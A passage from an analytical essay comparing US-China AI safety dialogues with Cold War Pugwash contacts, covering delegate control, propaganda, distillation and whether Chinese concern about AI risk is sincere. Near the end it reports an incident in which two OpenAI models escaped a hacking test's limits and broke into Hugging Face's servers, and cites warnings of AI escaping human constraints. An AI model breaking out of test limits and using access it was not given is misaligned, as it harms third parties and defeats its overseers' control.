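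The event was public, so anyone can compare what the two men said with their government's position. Xue defended Chinese regulation as flexible and gradual but admitted it had weaknesses. His emphasis on the United Nations and on poorer countries matched Chinese diplomacy. Zeng was less predictable. He told Sanders that a perfectly safe AI might be mathematically impossible, disagreed with Krueger about how a superintelligence would treat people, and said scientists must remain independent. Neither man criticised a particular Chinese policy or company. An American listener could learn what a well-connected Chinese expert was willing to say in public, but not what either man would have said without an official position to protect.

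Concordia AI says in its newsletter that Sun, Xiao, Cai and the other experts whose views it presents do not represent government policy but help to shape the debate inside China. On that view, an adviser's connections are a reason to talk to him, and the American scientists of the 1960s thought much the same about Topchiev. The claim would be more convincing if the newsletter gave an example of a Chinese decision that one of these experts had changed.

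Some critics themselves compared Sanders's event with the Cold War. Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* quotes a column that likens Sanders to Henry Wallace, the former vice-president who favoured friendlier relations with Moscow. The columnist says communists ran Wallace's 1948 presidential campaign. On the day of the panel, Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security". In the remarks quoted by Crooks and Liars (2026), a left-wing blog, Crawford talked about Sanders's old visit to the Soviet Union and his supposed sympathy for Chinese communism, but did not mention the panel or accuse its speakers of anything.

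Members of Congress have asked for investigations of the opposition to data centres rather than of AI talks. In June three House Republicans, led by Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, asked the FBI director and two White House advisers for a briefing on Chinese efforts to slow the building of American data centres. Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026) traces their claims to reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, and Power the Future, a group that campaigns against environmentalists. When reporters asked Trump whether he worried that China was paying for the movement, he said, "No, I'm not worried about it," according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*.

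Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate groups that oppose data centres for possible breaches of the law on foreign agents, Fox News reported. His letter mentioned the Sanders panel straight after a passage about foreign money, but did not say that such money had paid for the panel. In July Representative Lance Gooden of Texas asked the department to look into foreign interference in AI policy more broadly, citing state propaganda and foreign-linked charities (Gooden's office, *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*). Grogan had cited a claim that twelve groups opposed to data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. Those donors could be from any foreign country, so the figure does not show that any of the money came from the Chinese government.

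No American official seems to have publicly accused a scientists' dialogue on AI of being a front organisation, or opened an inquiry into who pays for one. Cotton's letter comes closest. The organisers could make such an accusation harder to sustain by naming their donors and saying who chose the participants from each country.

### Know-how and distillation

The remaining fear is that Chinese participants will learn things that help their country's companies. Congress has heard repeated testimony about Chinese espionage against the AI industry. At a June hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, some witnesses said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad measures aimed at Chinese people (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). A month later, former officials told the House Intelligence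 Committee that American agencies had not kept up with the threat, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

When Crawford and Brian Mast, the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, listed China's methods in April, they named smuggling, distillation and remote access to American technology, but not meetings. Distillation has since become the main complaint. In distillation, a company sends a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. It can spread the questions over many accounts under other names so that the stronger model's owner does not notice. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) recounts an April memo from the White House science office that described "industrial-scale" distillation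 campaigns, mostly from China.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to the technology news site The Next Web. Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

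The House committees on China and homeland security published their own findings on 20 November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report says that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American firms are helping to supply training data for Chinese models. Its recommendations include sharing information about threats and punishing illicit extraction. None of its five main findings concerns scientific dialogues.

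Dialogues don't obviously help with distillation. A company that wants another model's answers needs accounts, money and software, all of which it can get without meeting an American. American intelligence estimates in 1982 similarly attributed only a small share of technology losses to scientific contact. But a dialogue about safety could indirectly help a Chinese company distill a model if American engineers explained which questions get a model to reveal what it should conceal, or how they spot suspicious accounts.

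Singer addresses part of this problem by saying that neither side should explain how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology that could be used for weapons. As Sanders stated it, his proposal that top scientists share technical information has no such limits, and a security official would be right to ask for some. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide to running meetings between American and Chinese institutions, covers the meetings' risks as well as their benefits.

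Participants can follow a rule about what to share more easily in a formal session than over dinner. An engineer from a leading laboratory might let slip that a training method had failed, which could save a competitor months of work. Nobody seems to have reported such a case, but a participant who made this mistake might not realize it, and would have little reason to report it. The risk is smallest at an event like Sanders's, which had no private sessions, and largest in a closed meeting that includes people who build the most advanced models.

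Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that Washington also learns from talks, gaining valuable insight into China's advances, risks and weaknesses. Clark's comparison of the Chinese and American test results is a small example, since Americans learned from it that a Chinese laboratory was finding similar dangers.

The talks have also given Washington a chance to complain about distillation. Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. The American agencies published their advisory two months later, so the defense apparently had not satisfied them.

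## How closely the Chinese case resembles the Soviet one

Critics of Senator Sanders's panel judged its Chinese speakers by the posts they held, because nobody outside China has seen what instructions, if any, they received. Historians know more about the Chinese scientists who attended Pugwash. Gordon Barrett's *Minding the Gap* (2020), a chapter in Kraft and Sachse's volume, traces China's dealings with Pugwash from 1960 to 1985 using foreign ministry files from Beijing and the papers of the Oxford chemist Dorothy Hodgkin. The Chinese files are limited, but they show why Beijing sent a scientist to the conferences and later stopped.

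### How Beijing handled Pugwash

Nearly all the contact went through Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University. He attended the first conference in 1957, was the only Chinese participant at Lac Beauport in 1958 and Baden in 1959, and led the delegation to Moscow in 1960. Foreign affairs officials selected him, prepared him for the conferences and debriefed him afterwards.

Barrett's earlier article, *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*, adds that high-ranking party officials helped choose the Chinese participants, shape their message and set their objectives. The scientists were to win over sympathetic foreigners and show solidarity with the Soviet Union. In Moscow they may also have been meant to open a private channel to the incoming Kennedy administration.

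Beijing controlled Zhou much as Moscow controlled Topchiev. But Beijing's aim of opening a channel to the United States could have benefited Washington too, since the two governments had no diplomatic relations. China stopped attending afterwards, so any such channel cannot have lasted long.

Chinese officials had turned against Pugwash before the Moscow conference. In September 1960 the party group in China's scientific association complained that Soviet, American and British interests dominated the conferences, which were less sympathetic to China than other international bodies. Zhou endorsed this view in October, though Barrett suspects he was following the political mood. Beijing still sent a delegation to Moscow, to keep up the appearance of friendship with the Soviet Union. It then left Pugwash's formal invitations unanswered for most of the next 25 years.

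The American scientists broke with Cyrus Eaton to reassure Washington, but the break made Beijing more suspicious of them. Chinese officials liked Eaton because he had attacked American policy towards China, and as late as 1962 they cited the break as evidence of "reactionary" American influence over Pugwash.

China's withdrawal from Pugwash is useful evidence on the propaganda charge. Barrett writes that Chinese officials justified both joining and leaving by the propaganda value to their state. They left because Pugwash was not doing enough for them. They complained about American and British influence as well as Soviet influence, which suggests that they were not simply objecting to a Soviet front after the two communist powers had quarrelled.

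Pugwash scientists kept trying to bring China back. In 1965 Hodgkin, who had friends in both the Chinese and Ghanaian governments, sounded out the Chinese ambassador in Ghana about a small meeting there. The Americans were so keen that they agreed to leave Pugwash's name off the meeting. A coup in February 1966 overthrew Ghana's president and ended the plan. Beijing would probably have refused anyway, because the Americans wanted to discuss the Vietnam War and China's new atomic bomb.

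In February 1977 Hodgkin sent Zhou a personal note, hoping to avoid the bureaucracy, but officials handled his foreign correspondence. Zhou's reply repeated the party's current political themes and said he was too busy to travel.

Zhou was franker in person. On 13 July 1979 he was having lunch in the canteen at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, when Pugwash's secretary general, Martin Kaplan, walked in. Other physicists had arranged the encounter to look accidental. Zhou took Kaplan aside, supposedly to explain that he had no time for a meeting, and they talked for less than eight minutes. He said that a Chinese return would cause great difficulties for Pugwash's officers and any host country for the moment, but that China might soon come back to one of the large conferences. He thought that meetings on a single political issue were unlikely to attract Chinese scientists,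 and that it would be better for Americans or Britons to talk to them informally at big physics conferences.

Almost no records like Kaplan's summary of the conversation exist for the Soviet delegates. The summary shows that a scientist under close official control could still use a few private minutes to help Pugwash, though he had to disguise the conversation.

China returned to Pugwash in July 1985, at Campinas in Brazil, as part of a government campaign to prove its commitment to peace. Zhou had just become president of a new disarmament association with links to China's cabinet. Huang Zuqia, a physicist who had helped develop the Chinese hydrogen bomb, came with him, as did a representative of an organisation tied to the party's international department. The Chinese embassy sent an observer. Zhou's speech on the thirtieth anniversary of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto mostly restated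 Chinese nuclear policy.

A critic could fairly have called the Campinas delegation a propaganda exercise. It also let Western scientists meet a Chinese weapons designer, and it had lasting results. Zhou joined Pugwash's governing council, Chinese scientists became regular participants, and Beijing hosted the annual conference in 1991.

### What is known about control today

No comparable records are available for the AI dialogues. The most direct evidence is an early 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met.

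If the report is correct, these travellers have much the same duty to report home as Soviet technical visitors had in the 1980s. But the Chinese authorities seem to have worried mainly that travellers would reveal secrets or that a foreign government would detain them. Those worries do not show that Beijing tells dialogue participants what to say.

Universities and research institutes organise many of the unofficial talks. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held fourteen rounds on AI and international security since October 2019, according to CISS. The series continued through years when the US and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI.

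In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a report from the centre, one contributor describes discussions of loss of control over AI, cyber attacks, biological threats and the meaning of technical terms. The contributor noticed that many experts on both sides shared similar concerns, whatever their politics. This is first-hand testimony, but a sceptic would want an example of a Chinese participant disagreeing with Beijing.

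Another commentary on the centre's website is more suspicious of the subject, arguing that American talk of "existential risks" draws attention to Silicon Valley and makes its companies "essential partners in control". CISS contrasts this with China's description of AI safety as a global public good. The centre's contributors can evidently disagree about whether existential risk is a common fear or an American way of framing the problem, and they can take either position without criticising the Chinese government.

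A Substack essay, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, argues that prominent thinkers help inspire and shape Chinese policy, and that it does not all come from Xi Jinping. If this is right, a well-connected scientist may influence his government as well as speak for it. Topchiev did both when he took Leo Szilard's proposal for private talks to Khrushchev.

The nearest modern counterpart of the KGB is the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Alex Joske, an Australian security consultant, says in The China Project's *How China's state security controls its narrative in the West* that the ministry focuses above all on building influence. His book *Spies and Lies* (2022) opens with a talk Lin Di gave in April 2001 to foreign policy specialists at the National Press Club in Washington. Lin ran a Chinese cultural exchange organisation and had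 welcomed dozens of American officials, scholars and congressional staff to Beijing. Joske identifies him as the head of a bureau in the ministry.

According to The Cipher Brief's review of Joske's book, Chinese services tend to target influential individuals, through intermediaries, more than whole populations. Joske uses public records and interviews with intelligence officers to argue that the ministry promoted the idea of China's "peaceful rise" among decision-makers in the United States and Australia. His account resembles Levchenko's description of Arbatov's institute.

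It is easier to show who Lin worked for than what he achieved. Many Americans had commercial or strategic reasons to hope that China would rise peacefully, whatever he told them. The law professor Julian Ku put some of the responsibility on the audience in the title of his review, *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled* (2023). The Cold War evidence has the same weakness. Kraft and colleagues consider the Eastern bloc's attempts to influence Western debates about peace well documented, but the effect of those attempts on policy "far from clear".

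Chinese institutes with intelligence ties take part in unofficial talks. In 2009, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which Western specialists have long linked to the Ministry of State Security, began a series of meetings on cyber security with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Americans could take the link into account because it was widely known. Western scientists at Pugwash had less chance to take Pavlichenko's intelligence ties into account.

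There seems to be no public case of an intelligence officer recruiting anyone through a dialogue on AI safety. Such cases rarely become public, so their absence is only mildly reassuring. Organisers could reasonably ask participants about their affiliations and assume that some will report what they hear.

### The charges compared

The evidence is much better for some of the old charges than for others, and the same is true of their modern versions.

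| Charge | Cold War finding | Present evidence | Strength of the present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and control | Moscow and Beijing chose their delegates and told them what to argue | Participants' official posts are public, and some AI researchers reportedly have to account for trips abroad, but no instructions to a delegation have surfaced | Good for official ties, weak for control over what participants say |
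| Propaganda use | The Soviet party ordered publicity for the first Pugwash conference, and China joined and left according to propaganda value | Chinese official media use AI risk to criticise American policy, but nobody has shown that Beijing dictated a dialogue's statement | Good for the media, weak for the dialogues |
| Intelligence and technology loss | Intelligence officers attended meetings and exchanges, but scientific contact accounted for a small share of known technology losses | American officials point to distillation, smuggling and remote access, and nobody has publicly traced a loss to a dialogue | Good for distillation, almost none for dialogues |
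| Effect on policy | Scientists probably helped Soviet officials to accept limits on missile defence, and there is little sign that they weakened Western policy | The official talks have produced an agreement on an alert channel and statements of principle, but nobody has traced these to an unofficial meeting | Too little to judge |

Anyone assessing the AI talks now has roughly the same information about them as the Senate staff had about Pugwash in 1961. The Soviet archives later supported the staff's inferences from participants' official posts better than their inferences about pressure in the sessions. Similarly, Xue Lan's position on a government-backed committee is better evidence that he has to be careful than the similarity between his remarks and Chinese diplomacy is.

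American and Chinese AI researchers also have far more contact with each other than American and Soviet physicists did. They cite each other's papers, write some together, and have often studied at the same universities. MacroPolo, a former Paulson Institute think tank, estimated that more than a third of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

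American and Chinese scientists have many other ways to reach each other, which weakens the espionage charge against the dialogues but does not reduce the wider danger. An intelligence service that wants to know about an American laboratory can approach former classmates, co-authors or employees without waiting for a conference. Closing the dialogues would remove only a tiny part of the contact between the two research communities. These other contacts also make the unofficial meetings less valuable as a channel than Pugwash was in 1957, but the meetings still give specialists a setting in which to discuss dangers and government policy together.

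Americans can also examine Chinese technology directly. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that treats Chinese AI as a serious threat, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. It notes that they release models with open weights, which anyone in the world can download and run. An American engineer can test such a model for dangerous abilities without asking a Chinese colleague. In the 1960s, the best way for an American scientist to learn about a Soviet laboratory was often to visit it. But testing a model doesn't show what its developer is building next or what the Chinese government would do in a crisis, so Americans still have something to learn from talking to Chinese scientists.

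Company ownership of AI creates a risk that the Cold War offers little guidance on. Governments owned the most sensitive nuclear secrets during the Cold War, and American physicists who knew them held clearances and had rules about what they could say. Much of the valuable knowledge about AI belongs to companies and is not classified, so an engineer could give away an important training method without breaking any secrecy law. The Corson panel's reassuring finding covers open scientific communication, not conversations with employees of companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Those companies have strong commercial reasons to brief their staff before a meeting, but they may worry more about losing a product than about national security.

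The companies' role could also make a dialogue more useful. Pugwash scientists had to persuade governments to limit weapons, because only governments owned them, whereas an engineer who learns of a better safety test can persuade an employer to adopt it without waiting for a treaty. Such an effect would be hard to trace, since companies seldom explain where their testing methods came from.

The official results remain vague. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". The Chinese record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026).

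### Whether Chinese concern is staged

If Chinese officials and scientists only pretended to fear advanced AI, a dialogue about its dangers would be a waste of time or a way to slow the Americans down. Statements to foreigners cannot settle whether the fear is real. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects official Chinese warnings about losing control of AI. Its sources include speeches that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang gave at Davos and Xi gave at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, both knowing that foreigners were listening.

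Stronger evidence appeared in Chinese in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, on 16 November 2026. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), carries the name Qing Yuan. It warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and might even threaten human survival.

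According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. The same post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay does not call for slower development.

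The timing is another reason for caution. The essay came out three days before Xi met Trump, and the party knows that foreign analysts read *Qiushi*, so it could have been partly a signal to Washington. But the journal's website repeated the essay's warning about human survival after the summit, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a Chinese digest published on 27 November. The digest left out the essay's attack on export controls and its proposals for cooperation. An editor who thought the warning was a mistake, or useful only for the summit, could easily have cut it too.

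The warning is only one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan devotes more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan also accuses "individual countries" of using security as an excuse for repeated export controls and of forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, and argues that this has damaged trust so badly that the major powers struggle to cooperate on military AI or joint risk assessment.

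As a remedy, Qing Yuan proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because the two sides need to build trust first. This is an odd proposal for an essay that warns that AI may threaten human survival. American officials in 1963 similarly hoped that Pugwash would leave disarmament alone and discuss helping poorer countries. Harmless subjects are easier to agree on, but talks limited to them would not address the danger that Qing Yuan calls most alarming.

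A July commentary on the journal's website, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), combines alarm with propaganda more openly. It discusses an accident in which two OpenAI models escaped the limits of a hacking test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong writes that a long-held fear had finally come true. He or she cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI gets completely out of control, and quotes Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are mistaken. Zhong then blames America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety.

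Zhong's use of the accident against the United States does not show that the concern is false, since governments often make propaganda out of dangers they also take seriously. The accident was real, and OpenAI had disclosed it. In 1957 Gromyko likewise proposed to exploit a fear of nuclear testing that Western scientists had developed on their own.

Some evidence suggests that Beijing is not staging its fear of AI to slow American companies. If it were, it would probably express more alarm in English than in Chinese. But in September, after leaders of the American AI industry called for pacing the most advanced development, an opinion article in the state-run, English-language *China Daily* replied that AI needed a steering wheel more than brakes. A government trying to slow the Americans would have welcomed their call. That month a Chinese-language *Global Times* report, which Cowhig (2026)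 translated, covered Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

This comparison rests on only a few articles, and Chinese editors may have liked the *Global Times* story because the frightened researchers were American. But the comparison fits The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. It also fits Sheehan's earlier judgement, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to competition with other countries and to technological progress.

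Some of the concern is therefore probably genuine, but how much it affects decisions is unclear. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic but vital. Safety work that each country does for its own reasons depends less on whether the other is sincere.

Chinese companies are pursuing the kind of development that *Qiushi* warned about. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". If Beijing restrained this work, it would be giving up something Chinese companies want, and that would be much better evidence of its concern than another essay.
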